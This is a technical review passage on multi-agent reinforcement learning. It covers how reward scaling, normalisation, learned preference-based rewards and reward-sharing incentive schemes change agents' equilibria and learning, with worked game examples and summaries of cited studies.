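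Normalising each agent separately may not give the agents equal influence on a shared model. In *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) normalised each role separately but averaged the training loss over the length of each output. In mathematics, roles that wrote short verdicts then produced a disproportionately large share of the gradient, and the roles that solved the problems learned slowly. When Zeng and colleagues gave longer outputs more weight, one of these teams learned almost as fast as a team with separate models.

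Separate models can also learn at different speeds. In one of the teams, three solvers shared a set of trainable weights, and the program updated those weights three times for every update to the agent that combined their answers. The team's accuracy peaked and then declined. Merging the three updates into one delayed the decline.

### A small extra reward at full size

Group normalisation can also cancel a scale that a developer chose deliberately. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained a language-model agent on household tasks in a text-based environment. The agent got 10 for completing a task and 0 for failing. It also got a small reward at each step for improving its prediction of what it would observe next, equal to

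λ(Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁),

where Φₜ is the accuracy of the prediction, between 0 and 1, and λ is 0.1. The intermediate terms cancel over an episode, so these rewards add up to at most 0.1, or 1% of the reward for success.

The program trained on groups of four attempts. When all four failed, the only differences within the group came from the prediction rewards and a small penalty for invalid actions. If we leave out the penalty and write s for an attempt's total change in accuracy, its normalised advantage is

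λ(s − mean(s)) / (λ·std(s) + ε) ≈ (s − mean(s)) / std(s).

The size of λ no longer matters as long as ε is negligible. Wang tested λ at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and in all three cases the largest advantages were between about 7 and 9, compared with about 0.1 without the division. Advantages can be this large because the program pooled the steps of all four attempts, up to 200 in total.

In all three cases, the agent ended with a success rate of 0 or 1%, against 49.5% for an agent with no prediction reward. A collapsed agent predicted its observations perfectly, used all 50 steps and completed no tasks. Wang compares this to the "dark room problem", the question of why a creature that tries to avoid surprise doesn't just stay in a dark room.

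When Wang kept the prediction reward but removed the division, the success rate was 51.6%. Keeping the division but ignoring groups where every attempt failed gave 39.6%. When the division was removed after an agent had collapsed, the agent still failed every task in 11 further evaluations.

The extra reward resembles potential-based shaping, but the proof of invariance doesn't cover it because Φ depends on the agent's predictions, not only on the state of the environment. The program also normalised each step's reward separately, so the cancellation over the episode didn't limit the size of the updates.

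This is a single-agent study, so it doesn't show whether the same effect can move several agents to a different equilibrium. But the algebra applies to any group in which the main rewards are equal. For example, if a team fails every attempt at a task, normalisation could enlarge a small bonus for one agent.

### How the critic and the optimiser respond to scale

Even with normalised advantages, training can depend on the reward scale, because the critic may still learn to predict returns in their original units. In single-agent experiments, *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) found that rescaling rewards could have a large effect, but the effect was inconsistent across environments and scales. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) reports that multiplying rewards by a suitable constant more than doubled PPO's average reward in three simulated movement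 tasks and worked as well as running return scaling. The paper suggests that the constant helps by bringing the rewards closer in size to the critic's initial predictions.

The critic can affect the actor through gradient clipping. Many programs combine the gradients of both networks into one vector g and, if it is longer than a limit G, multiply it by G/‖g‖. Larger rewards make the critic's gradient longer, so clipping shrinks the actor's gradient more.

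The critic can also affect the actor directly if they share layers. Suppose the actor's gradient for one shared parameter is 1 and the critic's is −0.5. The sum is 0.5, so the parameter moves in the direction that helps the actor. If larger rewards make the critic's gradient four times as large while the actor's stays at 1, the sum becomes −1 and the parameter moves the other way. The optimiser Adam doesn't prevent this, because it can cancel a factor that multiplies the whole sum but not one that multiplies only the critic's part.

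### Losing cooperation after it has been learned

*After Cooperation Is Learned* (Hao, Yue and colleagues, October 2026) tested these effects by continuing to train agents that had already learned to cooperate, with all rewards multiplied by 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 or 4. Scaling all rewards equally leaves the equilibria unchanged, so any difference must come from learning. Both agents used PPO with normalised advantages and shared one network.

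They compared three versions of the program:

- **Shared layers:** The actor and critic use the same early layers, and both of them change those layers.
- **Blocked critic:** The critic uses the same early layers but can't change them.
- **No critic:** The actor learns from the returns of complete episodes.

All three versions started from the same cooperative actor. Hao and colleagues evaluated the agents regularly with the original rewards and counted cooperation as lost after five failed evaluations in a row.

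In the first environment, MinEx, two agents repeatedly produce and exchange two goods. Each agent is better at producing a different one, so both gain if they specialise and trade. The researchers used three versions of the game in which grim trigger makes cooperation an equilibrium. They ran each version 20 times at each reward scale, using Adam and gradient clipping. The next table shows how many of the 60 runs at each scale lost cooperation.

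| Reward scale | Shared layers | Blocked critic | No critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 30 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 56 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 60 | 4 | 0 |

With shared layers, the agents nearly always kept cooperating at the two smallest scales and always stopped at the largest. At scale 4, cooperation lasted for 43% of training on average.

Weak incentives don't explain these losses. Agents with shared layers lost cooperation in 45 of 100 runs in the version of the game where cheating came closest to being worthwhile, and in 60 of 100 in the version with the strongest incentive not to cheat.

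Hao and colleagues also measured the gradients in one update. Raising the scale from 0.25 to 4 barely changed the actor's gradient in the shared layers, from 0.158 to 0.151. The critic's gradient in the same layers rose from 0.22 to 8.51, or from about 1.4 times the actor's to 56 times.

Gradient clipping also shrank the gradients sharply, multiplying them by 0.36 at scale 0.25 and by 0.01 at scale 4. Agents with the blocked critic had almost the same shrinkage but rarely lost cooperation in MinEx, so clipping alone is unlikely to be the main cause of the loss. Adam can cancel much of a steady reduction in gradient size.

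The second environment, CleanUp-lite, is a small grid where two agents harvest apples and clean a polluted river. Cleaning takes time away from harvesting but preserves future apples. Here the researchers used plain gradient descent, without Adam or clipping, and ran each combination of program and scale 20 times. With shared layers, the agents stopped cooperating in 11 of 20 runs at scale 4 and in none at lower scales. With a blocked critic or no critic, they never stopped cooperating.

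This comparison isolates the critic's direct effect better, because under plain gradient descent without clipping, the critic can't affect the actor's first update in any other way. The result also didn't depend on one exact starting policy. When the researchers repeated the test at scale 4 with the original actor and four slightly altered copies, the agents stopped cooperating in 19 of 25 runs with shared layers and in none with the other two versions.

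Hao and colleagues checked whether the critic's updates were pushing the agents towards failure by moving the shared layers slightly in the direction of the extra change that the critic caused. This brought the agents closer to failing the test for cooperation in CleanUp-lite, but the evidence in MinEx was weaker.

They then exchanged the two optimiser settings, with very different results:

| Environment | Optimiser | Runs that lost cooperation |
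|---|---|---|
| MinEx | Adam with clipping | Mostly those with shared layers and a scale of 1 or more |
| CleanUp-lite | Plain gradient descent | Only some with shared layers at scale 4 |
| MinEx | Plain gradient descent | None of 225 |
| CleanUp-lite | Adam with clipping | All 300 |

In MinEx with plain gradient descent, the agents kept cooperating at every reward scale, even though their parameters continued to change. In CleanUp-lite with Adam, they stopped cooperating at every scale, with or without a critic. A large reward scale and a critic that changes the shared layers therefore don't always destroy cooperation, and agents can stop cooperating without either.

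The failures in CleanUp-lite with Adam are hard to interpret. The starting actor imitated a scripted cooperative policy and did well in tests, but Hao and colleagues didn't show that this policy was an equilibrium, so the agents may have had an incentive to deviate from it.

Value-target normalisation should reduce the effect of reward scale, because it keeps the critic's targets similar at any scale, but none of the three versions in the study included it. Blocking the critic's access to the shared layers reduced the effect in both settings where scale made a difference.

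The MinEx results show that agents can abandon cooperation after a change in reward scale, even though cooperating is still an equilibrium. The test measured only whether the agents were still cooperating, so it doesn't show whether those that stopped had reached another equilibrium. Every run also began with cooperating agents, so the results don't show whether a larger scale makes untrained agents more or less likely to learn to cooperate.

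## Learned reward models and approximate payoffs

Normalisation changes the unit of rewards that a program already has. Rewards learned from people's judgements have no original unit, because the judgements leave the scale and part of the offset undetermined. The invariance theorem often allows the resulting differences in scale and offset. But the learned rewards can also be wrong, and even a small error can add or remove an equilibrium.

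### What comparisons determine

Raters usually choose the better of two outputs instead of scoring each one. In the Bradley-Terry model, the standard description of such choices, a rater prefers x to y with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β[r(x) − r(y)])),

where r is the reward and β > 0 measures how consistent the rater is. With β = 1, a rater prefers x 73% of the time if it is worth 1 more than y, and 88% of the time if it is worth 2 more.

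Only the difference between the two rewards matters, so adding the same amount to both has no effect. If raters only compare answers to the same prompt, each prompt's rewards can have their own offset. The comparisons don't determine the scale either, because β and the reward difference appear only as a product. A 73% preference could come from a difference of 1 with β = 1, or 10 with β = 0.1. Programs commonly set β to 1, which gives larger reward differences when the raters are more consistent.

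*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows how far unlimited comparisons with a known β determine a single agent's rewards. Comparisons of complete episodes determine the rewards of all reachable steps, except for potential-based shaping with the same potential in every starting state. This shaping shifts all returns equally, so it is harmless. If raters can also compare fragments of any length, including a single step against an empty fragment, the comparisons determine the reward of every possible step exactly. But if raters only compare fragments of equal length, a constant added to every step's reward cancels, so the learned rewards can contain the kind of offset that makes agents prolong or shorten episodes.

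Raters who make mistakes can reveal more than perfect raters. Skalse and colleagues explain that the rate of mistakes shows how far apart two rewards are, while perfect raters reveal only which is higher. In Battle of the Sexes, perfect raters would always prefer that player 1 match player 2. That preference is enough to find the pure equilibria but not the mixed one, which depends on player 1 valuing a match on A twice as much as a match on B.

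The extra information is reliable only if the mistakes follow the formula. Suppose a fifth of the judgements are coin tosses and the rest follow it with β = 1. The 88% and 73% preferences become 80% and 68%, so the program infers gains of 1.42 and 0.78 from matching on A and B, instead of 2 and 1. In the mixed equilibrium, player 2's probability of A rises from 0.33 to 0.35. Collecting more judgements of the same kind wouldn't correct the error.

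The Bradley-Terry model also can't represent cyclic preferences. If raters prefer x to y, y to z and z to x by equal margins, the best fit gives all three the same reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that real preferences can contain such cycles. It describes methods that instead treat training as a game between two policies, each trained to produce the output that people prefer, and look for an equilibrium.

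### When the context includes other agents' actions

In multi-agent training, the context for a comparison may include what the other agents did. Suppose raters compare player 1's actions in Battle of the Sexes, always with player 2's action fixed, and the program centres the learned rewards at 0 in each context.

| | Player 2 chose A | Player 2 chose B |
|---|---|---|
| **Raters who prefer A for player 1** | 88% | 27% |
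| **Player 1's original payoffs for A and B** | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Player 1's learned rewards for A and B** | 1, −1 | −0.5, 0.5 |

The learned rewards are 1 lower than the original payoffs when player 2 chooses A and 0.5 lower when player 2 chooses B. By the invariance theorem, this offset does not change the equilibria of a one-shot game. It may change them in a game with several steps, because player 2 can react to player 1's earlier actions.

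Even in the one-shot game, these comparisons can't show which equilibrium player 1 prefers. That would require comparing (A, A) with (B, B), which belong to different contexts. The program could add 10 to both rewards in the second column and fit the judgements equally well.

If player 2's raters are half as consistent as player 1's, player 2's learned rewards are half as large, relative to true payoffs, as player 1's. This unintended difference in scale can change the equilibrium the agents reach.

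Rater consistency can also vary between contexts. For example, raters might find player 1's choice easier to judge when player 2 chose A. If they are twice as consistent in that case, the learned gain from matching on A doubles, while the gain from matching on B stays the same. As we saw earlier, a scale that depends on the opponent's action moves the mixed equilibrium.

### From payoff errors to approximate equilibria

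Suppose the program has the right scale and offsets, but its estimates are slightly wrong, so that each player's learned payoff differs from its true payoff by at most δ for every joint action. An equilibrium of the learned game is then a 2δ-equilibrium of the true game, meaning that no player can gain more than 2δ by changing only its own strategy.

To prove this, let σ be an equilibrium of the learned game and b any other strategy for player i. Expected payoffs are weighted averages of the payoffs in the table, so the learned ones are also within δ of the true ones. Therefore

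uᵢ(b, σ₋ᵢ) ≤ ûᵢ(b, σ₋ᵢ) + δ ≤ ûᵢ(σ) + δ ≤ uᵢ(σ) + 2δ.

The middle step holds because σ is an equilibrium of the learned game, and the other two use the limit on the error.

The same argument works in the other direction, so every true equilibrium is a 2δ-equilibrium of the learned game. Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues (2019) prove both directions in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games*. Training often ends only near an equilibrium. If it reaches an ε-equilibrium of the learned game, that is an (ε + 2δ)-equilibrium of the true game.

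This bound counts a harmless offset as an error. *Dynamics in near-potential games* (Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo, 2013) avoids this by using the maximum pairwise difference, which is the largest gap between two games in what a player gains or loses by switching actions. Any offset that the player can't influence cancels out. If this difference is d, every equilibrium of one game is a d-equilibrium of the other. The measure suits rewards learned from comparisons, because comparisons also measure differences. Payoff errors of at most δ give a d of at most 2δ.

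### Rescaling doesn't reduce the error

The tolerance ε must scale with each player's payoffs. If we multiply the payoffs in Battle of the Sexes by 0.05, a match gives one player 0.1 and the other 0.05. No player can gain more than 0.1 by switching, so every pair of strategies is a 0.1-equilibrium, including those where the players always mismatch. With the original payoffs, the same pairs are 2-equilibria.

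Scaling learned rewards also can't reduce their errors relative to the payoff differences between actions. Suppose one action is truly 0.05 better than another, and the learned difference could be wrong by 0.1. Multiplying the learned rewards by 100 turns these into 5 and 10, so the possible error is still twice the true difference.

More consistent raters and a larger reward scale both increase the average size of the learned rewards, but only more consistent raters make the ranking of outputs more reliable. Suppose output x is worth 0.2 more than output y and 100 raters compare them. With β = 1, each rater prefers x with probability 0.55, so a majority prefers y about 14% of the time. Multiplying the learned rewards by 5 doesn't change which output gets the higher reward. If the raters were five times as consistent (β = 5), each would prefer x with probability 0.73, and a majority would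 almost never prefer y.

### What an error of 0.1 can do

An error matters most when two actions have nearly equal payoffs. In the following game, player 1 gains only 0.05 by choosing A instead of B when player 2 chooses A.

| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses A** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Player 1 chooses B** | 2.95, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both (A, A) and (B, B) are equilibria of the true game. Suppose the reward model overestimates player 1's payoff for playing B against A by 0.1, giving 3.05 instead of 2.95. B then appears better for player 1 whatever player 2 does, so the learned game loses both (A, A) and the mixed equilibrium, and only (B, B) remains.

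The opposite error adds an equilibrium. If the true payoff is 3.05 and the learned payoff is 2.95, (A, A) is an equilibrium of the learned game but not of the true one. Player 1 could gain 0.05 in the true game by deviating, which is less than the limit of 2δ = 0.2.

That limit applies only to what a player could gain by switching alone. When the error removes (A, A), players who reach (B, B) each get 1 instead of 3. The guarantee still holds, because (B, B) is an exact equilibrium of the true game.

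If the 2.95 is replaced with 2, each player would lose 1 by switching away from either pure equilibrium. Even if all eight payoffs are wrong by up to 0.1, this loss can't fall below 0.8, so both equilibria remain. No pure equilibrium appears at a mismatch, because either player can still gain at least 0.8 by switching. The mixed equilibrium moves, but player 2's probability of A stays between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.5 in the true game. In general, a pure equilibrium survives if every switch away from it would lower the switching player's payoff by more than 2δ.

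### Estimating a game from samples

Researchers have studied the same problem in games whose payoffs come from a simulator with random results. They run the simulator many times for each joint action, average the payoffs and solve the resulting game. *Strategic analysis with simulation-based games* (2009) reviews early results on how close the solutions come to true equilibria. Vorobeychik's *Probabilistic analysis of simulation-based games* examines what happens as the number of samples grows without limit. Areyan Viqueira and colleagues prove guarantees for a finite number of samples.

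*Regret Pruning for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games* (Mishra, Cousins and Greenwald, 2022) gives a formula for the possible error in average payoffs after a given number of samples. Suppose payoffs from single runs of Battle of the Sexes vary over a range of 2, and we want a 95% chance that all eight average payoffs are within 0.1 of the truth. The formula requires 1,154 runs of each joint action. If all payoffs were 10 times as large, it would require about 115,000 runs for an accuracy of 0.1, but still 1,154 for an accuracy of 1, because for a given game and confidence level the number of runs depends only on the ratio of the range to the permitted error.

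A program can use fewer runs by no longer sampling outcomes that are very unlikely to be best responses. Mishra and colleagues found that an earlier guarantee for this method covered exact equilibria of the estimated game but not approximate ones, which may be all that a program can find. Their corrected method covers both. In some experiments it needed up to 50% fewer runs than a method that stopped sampling a payoff only once its estimate was accurate enough.

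*Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games* (2022) extends the two-way guarantee to any property of a game that changes at most in proportion to changes in the payoffs. The equilibrium that agents reach is not such a property, as the game with the 2.95 payoff shows. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that many methods still treat the estimated game as perfectly accurate.

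### Small errors can change how agents learn

Agents don't necessarily stay at an outcome that is nearly an equilibrium. Candogan and colleagues give an example with a small positive θ.

| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses A** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 chooses B** | 1, 0 | θ, 2 |

Suppose the players take turns and switch whenever doing so raises their own payoff. From (A, A), player 1 switches to B, and then player 2 does too. They stay at (B, B), the only equilibrium.

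If θ becomes −θ, player 1 gains θ by leaving (B, B) for A. Player 2 then switches back to A, and the players cycle through all four outcomes forever. With θ = 0.05, an error of 0.1 in one payoff is enough to cause this. (B, B) is still a 0.05-equilibrium, but the players keep returning to (B, A), where player 2 could gain 2 by switching. The exact equilibrium is now mixed, and players who only make improving switches between pure actions can't reach it.

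Their other example resembles rock-paper-scissors. A win is worth 1, a loss 0, and a tie either 1 + θ or 1 − θ to both players. The players use fictitious play and start by choosing the same action. If a tie is worth slightly more than a win, they keep choosing that action. If it is worth slightly less, both switch to the action that would beat it, later to the one that beats that, and so on. They stay with each action longer than the one before, so their average choices never approach the only equilibrium, in which each action has probability 1/3.

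### Why errors are less harmful near potential games

Candogan and colleagues prove that such large effects can't occur in games close enough to a potential game. Suppose a game has h joint actions and its maximum pairwise difference from some potential game is d. If players take turns switching to actions that raise their own payoffs, they eventually stay among outcomes where no player can gain more than dh by switching.

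For the proof, suppose the players keep returning to the same outcome. In the potential game, each switch changes the switching player's payoff by the same amount as the potential f. Since f ends the loop where it began, these changes add up to 0. In the actual game, each change can differ from the corresponding change in the potential game by at most d, and a loop that visits no outcome twice has at most h switches, so the gains add up to at most dh. Each gain is positive, so none can exceed dh.

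Battle of the Sexes is a potential game with four joint actions. If every learned payoff is within 0.05 of the true payoff, d is at most 0.1, so the players end at a joint action where neither can gain more than 0.4 in the learned game by switching actions alone. If their actions don't match, each can gain at least 0.9 by switching, so they must end at (A, A) or (B, B), but the guarantee doesn't determine which.

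The bound rules out no outcomes in the game with the four-outcome loop above. The gains in that loop add up to more than 4, so the game is more than 1 away from any potential game and dh is more than 4, but no player can ever gain more than 2.

Candogan and colleagues also give an example where the guarantees are useful. Two coworkers each choose whether to work, shirk at the office or shirk at home.

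| | Player 2 works | Player 2 shirks at the office | Player 2 shirks at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 works** | 90, 90 | −12, −12 | 48, 48 |
| **Player 1 shirks at the office** | −12, −12 | 1, −1 | 24, 24 |
| **Player 1 shirks at home** | 48, 48 | 24, 24 | 1, −1 |

The payoffs of 1 and −1 prevent this from being a potential game. Replacing them with 0 gives a potential game at a distance of 1 from the original. With nine joint actions, players who make improving switches must end at an outcome where no one can gain more than 9 by switching. The only such outcome is both players working, because in every other outcome some player can gain at least 24 by switching. Log-linear learners who rarely make mistakes also spend nearly all their time there. The bound is weaker under fictitious play, but each player still works at least 88% of the time in the long run.

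Per-agent scales don't affect improving switches or fictitious play, so in a 2011 version of the paper, Candogan and colleagues also search for the scales that bring a game closest to a potential game. They require every scale to be at least 1. Without a lower limit, shrinking all the payoffs would bring any game as close as we like to a potential game without changing how these players behave.

### Inferring rewards in Markov games

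In a Markov game, small reward errors add up over time. If every learned reward is within δ of the true reward and the learned game uses the true state transitions, each joint policy's discounted return is within δ/(1 − γ) of its true value. By the earlier proof, an equilibrium of the learned game is a 2δ/(1 − γ)-equilibrium of the true one. An error of 0.01 per step therefore gives a tolerance of 0.2 at γ = 0.9 and 2 at γ = 0.99.

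*On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025) proves a more detailed bound that weights each error by how often the agents encounter it, either when they all follow the learned equilibrium or when one agent deviates from it. The rewards therefore need to be accurate even in situations that agents at an equilibrium would never visit.

This makes it hard to infer rewards just by watching agents at an equilibrium. Freihaut and Ramponi use a Stag Hunt to illustrate the problem. If we see both players hunting stag, we learn only that neither would gain by being the only one to switch to hare. The following two sets of rewards both fit this observation.

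| Joint action | First possible rewards | Second possible rewards |
|---|---|---|
| **Both hunt stag** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Only player 1 hunts stag** | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| **Only player 2 hunts stag** | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| **Both hunt hare** | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |

In the original game, it is also an equilibrium for both players to hunt hare. With the first set of rewards, hunting stag is always better, so that equilibrium disappears. It also disappears with the second set, but the two outcomes where only one player hunts stag become equilibria. Watching the players for longer wouldn't help us tell these games apart, because the players never try anything else.

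Freihaut and Ramponi propose assuming that the observed agents maximise reward plus an entropy bonus. Such agents choose every action with nonzero probability, and if the bonus is large enough, there is only one equilibrium. How often an agent chooses an action also shows how strongly it prefers that action, but only on average over the other agents' actions.

For example, player 1 chose A with probability 0.57 in the earlier Battle of the Sexes at a temperature of 1. Gains of 2 from matching on A and 1 from matching on B explain that probability, but so would gains of 0.67 and 0, which would give player 1 no reason to match on B.

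Comparisons can supply the missing information if they cover deviations from an equilibrium as well as the equilibrium itself. In *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) study agents that each have their own Bradley-Terry model of preferences over recorded episodes. They prove that recordings of an equilibrium alone are not enough to find an approximate equilibrium, but that recordings which also cover every possible deviation by one agent are. The algorithm in their proof is too slow for practical use.

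*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) studies a similar problem in which some of the data may be corrupted. According to the paper, preference data must meet an extra condition because the program learns rewards only from differences between episodes. For instance, if one agent behaves the same way in both episodes of every pair, its effect on the reward cancels out and the program can't estimate it.

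Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested practical versions of these ideas in four simulated tasks. They simulated the human preferences and varied the skill of the recorded agents while keeping the number of episodes the same. The next table shows the trained agents' average reward in two of the tasks. In Reference, each agent must reach a target that only the other agent knows at first. In Overcooked, two agents handle objects on a grid.

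| Recorded teams | Reference | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|
| Experts only | −29.0 | 3.4 |
| Experts and random agents | −18.8 | 35.3 |
| The same, plus expert teams with one weaker member | −18.8 | 221.8 |
| The same, plus teams of weaker agents | −18.9 | 238.9 |

In Overcooked, the largest improvement came from adding expert teams with one weaker member, as the theory suggests. In Reference, random agents were enough. In Spread, the choice of recordings made almost no difference, and in Tag, a chase game, the share of expert play mattered more than variety. These experiments measured reward, so they don't show how close the agents came to an equilibrium.

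The scale of the learned rewards mattered too. The program penalised actions that were rare in the recordings, because the recordings contained little evidence about them. It first normalised the learned reward to make it comparable to the penalty. Without normalisation, more consistent raters would have produced larger learned rewards, making the penalty relatively weaker. In Overcooked, agents trained with the normalised reward scored 0 when the penalty had a weight of 0.1, about 150 at a weight of 1, and 239 at a weight of 10.

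## Methods that compare or combine agents' rewards

The invariance theorem applies to an agent that compares only its own payoffs. Some training methods make an agent's training signal depend on other agents' rewards, usually to encourage cooperation. Rescaling or shifting one agent's reward then changes what the other agents are trying to maximise, which can change the equilibria themselves.

### Adding another agent's reward

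Suppose two agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If each agent maximises its own reward plus w times the other's, its combined reward is 3 + 3w when both cooperate and 5 when it defects alone, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium when w is at least 2/3.

If the program halves agent 2's reward before mixing, agent 1 compares 3 + 1.5w with 5 and needs a w of at least 4/3. Agent 2 needs a w of at least 1/3, because agent 1's reward is now twice as large relative to its own.

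When w = 1, both agents maximise the total reward. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a simple cooperative variant of ordinary multi-agent training.

| Outcome | Total reward | Total after halving agent 2's reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 6 | 4.5 |
| **Only agent 1 defects** | 5 | 5 |
| **Only agent 2 defects** | 5 | 2.5 |
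| **Both defect** | 2 | 1.5 |

After the halving, the only equilibrium is for agent 1 to defect and agent 2 to cooperate, which leaves agent 2 with 0 in every round.

Adding a constant to agent 2's reward doesn't change agent 1's incentives here, because it adds the same amount to agent 1's signal at every outcome. An offset to agent 2's reward that depends on agent 1's action does change them. For example, a bonus of 4 to agent 2 whenever agent 1 cooperates leaves agent 2's own best responses unchanged. Once the rewards are mixed, though, the bonus gives agent 1 an extra 4w for cooperating and lowers the w that agent 1 needs to cooperate from 2/3 to 2/7.

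Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, study agents that each keep a share s of their reward and give the rest to the others. In this game, cooperation is best whatever the other agent does if s is at most 3/5, which corresponds to w = 2/3. Multiplying all rewards by the same factor doesn't change this limit. They also prove that equal sharing always resolves a social dilemma, defined as a game where each agent's cooperation always raises the total reward. Halving agent 2's reward breaks that condition, because agent 1's cooperation now lowers the total from 5 to 4.5. The limit on s falls to 3/7, so equal sharing (s = 1/2) no longer works. Scaling agents' rewards separately violates the method's assumption that rewards are in a common currency that all players value equally.

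### Disliking unequal rewards

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, train agents that dislike inequality. With two agents, agent 1's signal is

u₁ − α·max(u₂ − u₁, 0) − β·max(u₁ − u₂, 0),

where α is the weight on envy and β the weight on guilt. Suppose β is 0.5. If both agents cooperate, their rewards are equal and agent 1 gets 3. If agent 1 defects alone, its lead of 5 costs it 2.5 and leaves it with 2.5, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

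Adding 5 to agent 2's reward alone stops mutual cooperation from being an equilibrium. If both cooperate, agent 1 has 3 and agent 2 has 8, so agent 1's signal is at most 3, and lower if it includes an envy penalty. If agent 1 defects while agent 2 cooperates, both have 5 and agent 1's signal is 5. The guilt penalty no longer deters agent 1 from defecting, because agent 1 is never ahead of agent 2.

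Adding 5 to both agents' rewards would not matter, because the difference between the rewards would stay the same. Scaling both rewards by the same factor is also harmless, because it multiplies every term in the signal by that factor.

In longer games, agents often earn rewards at different times, so Hughes and colleagues compare running sums in which older rewards count for less. A constant bonus builds up in such a sum. If each past reward keeps 97% of its weight per step, a bonus of 0.1 per step eventually raises the sum by about 3.3.

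### Incentives of a fixed size

Agents can also reward one another for cooperating. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduces LIO, in which each agent learns how much reward to give others by estimating how those rewards will change the recipients' behaviour. The paper proves that two LIO agents with exact gradients converge to mutual cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma with one particular set of payoffs.

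For each game, the researchers set by hand an upper limit on the reward one agent can give another, so that this reward could exceed the loss from cooperating. In their Escape Room game, one agent loses 1 by pulling a lever so that another can leave and collect 10. The limit is 2, which covers this loss. If all the game's rewards were three times as large, the loss would be 3, and a limit of 2 would no longer cover it.

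MATE, which Phan and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses tokens of a fixed value x. An agent whose situation has improved sends a token to its neighbours, and they send back a positive or negative one. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, work out what this does to a Prisoner's Dilemma. With tokens, the payoff for mutual cooperation rises from R to R + 2x, the payoff for cooperating alone rises from S to S + x, and the payoff for defecting alone falls from T to T − x. Mutual defection still pays P. Cooperating is therefore best whatever the other does if

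x ≥ max{P − S, (T − R)/3}.

In the game above, the two numbers are 1 and 2/3, so a token of 1 is just enough. If we multiply all payoffs by 10, the token has to be at least 10. If the token stayed at 1, an agent facing a cooperator would get 32 by cooperating and 49 by defecting. Adding the same offset to every payoff doesn't change the required token, because the offset cancels in both differences.

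Experiments suggest that a token can be too large, although this formula sets no upper limit. *MEDIATE* (Altmann, Winter and colleagues, 2024) tested MATE in the Coin Game, where an agent gains 1 for each coin it collects, but if the coin is another agent's colour, that other agent loses 2. With two agents, all rewards multiplied by 0.1 and a token of 1, only 69% of the coins that agents collected were their own colour, compared with 50% without incentives. By the formula, that token should have been more than large enough. A version in which the agents adjusted the token during training and agreed on a common value reached 97%. With the original rewards, tokens of 1 and 2 each worked well when both agents used the same value, but cooperation fell when one agent used 1 and the other used 2.

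### DRIVE: incentives based on reward differences

Altmann, Phan and colleagues propose DRIVE, which replaces fixed tokens with differences between the agents' own rewards. With two agents, each step works as follows:

1. An agent checks whether its latest reward, plus the discounted value it predicts for the next situation, is at least the value it predicted for the current one. If so, it sends its reward to the other agent.
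2. The other agent replies with its own average reward in the current round of training, minus the number it received.
3. The sender adds the reply to its reward, and the replier subtracts it.

With more than two agents, each agent uses the lowest reply it received and the lowest it sent, so the worst-off neighbour has the most influence.

Suppose agent 1 keeps defecting while agent 2 cooperates. Agent 1 gets 5 and reports it. Agent 2's average is 0, so it replies with −5. Agent 1 then trains on a reward of 0 and agent 2 on a reward of 5.

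| Outcome | Original rewards | Rewards after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| **Only agent 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 0, 5 |
| **Only agent 2 defects** | 0, 5 | 5, 0 |
| **Both defect** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating is now best whatever the other agent does, so mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium.

In general, a lone sender ends up with the other agent's average reward, so the full swap happens only if the defection has lasted long enough to determine agent 2's average. If agent 1 defects for the first time after nine rounds of mutual cooperation, agent 2's average falls from 3 to 2.7, so agent 1 trains on 2.7, only slightly less than the 3 it would have got by cooperating.

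The invariance proof assumes that an outside change multiplies every agent's reward by the same c > 0 and adds the same b. The average and the reported reward both change in this way, so b cancels in each reply, and the reply is multiplied by c. The final training reward becomes c times the old one plus b, and normalising the returns then removes both c and b. The proof also assumes that c and b stay constant within each round of training, though they can change between rounds, and that all agents follow the protocol truthfully.

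Altmann, Phan and colleagues stress that their results concern incentives and don't guarantee that learning converges. Their proof also doesn't cover the check in step 1. In their implementation, the predicted values come from a critic trained on normalised returns, but the reward in the check is not normalised. A large enough negative offset would therefore make the check fail for every agent. No agent would then send a reward, so they would all face the original dilemma again.

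The proof doesn't cover changes to one agent's reward either. Suppose we add 5 to agent 2's reward alone. When both agents cooperate and report their rewards, agent 2 gets 8, subtracts the 5 it sent and adds the −5 it received, which leaves −2. If agent 2 defects while agent 1 cooperates, and only agent 2 reports, agent 2 gets agent 1's average of 0, so mutual cooperation is no longer an equilibrium. This result depends on who reports, because if agent 1 also reported, agent 2 would get −10 for defecting and prefer to cooperate.

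### How DRIVE performed when rewards changed

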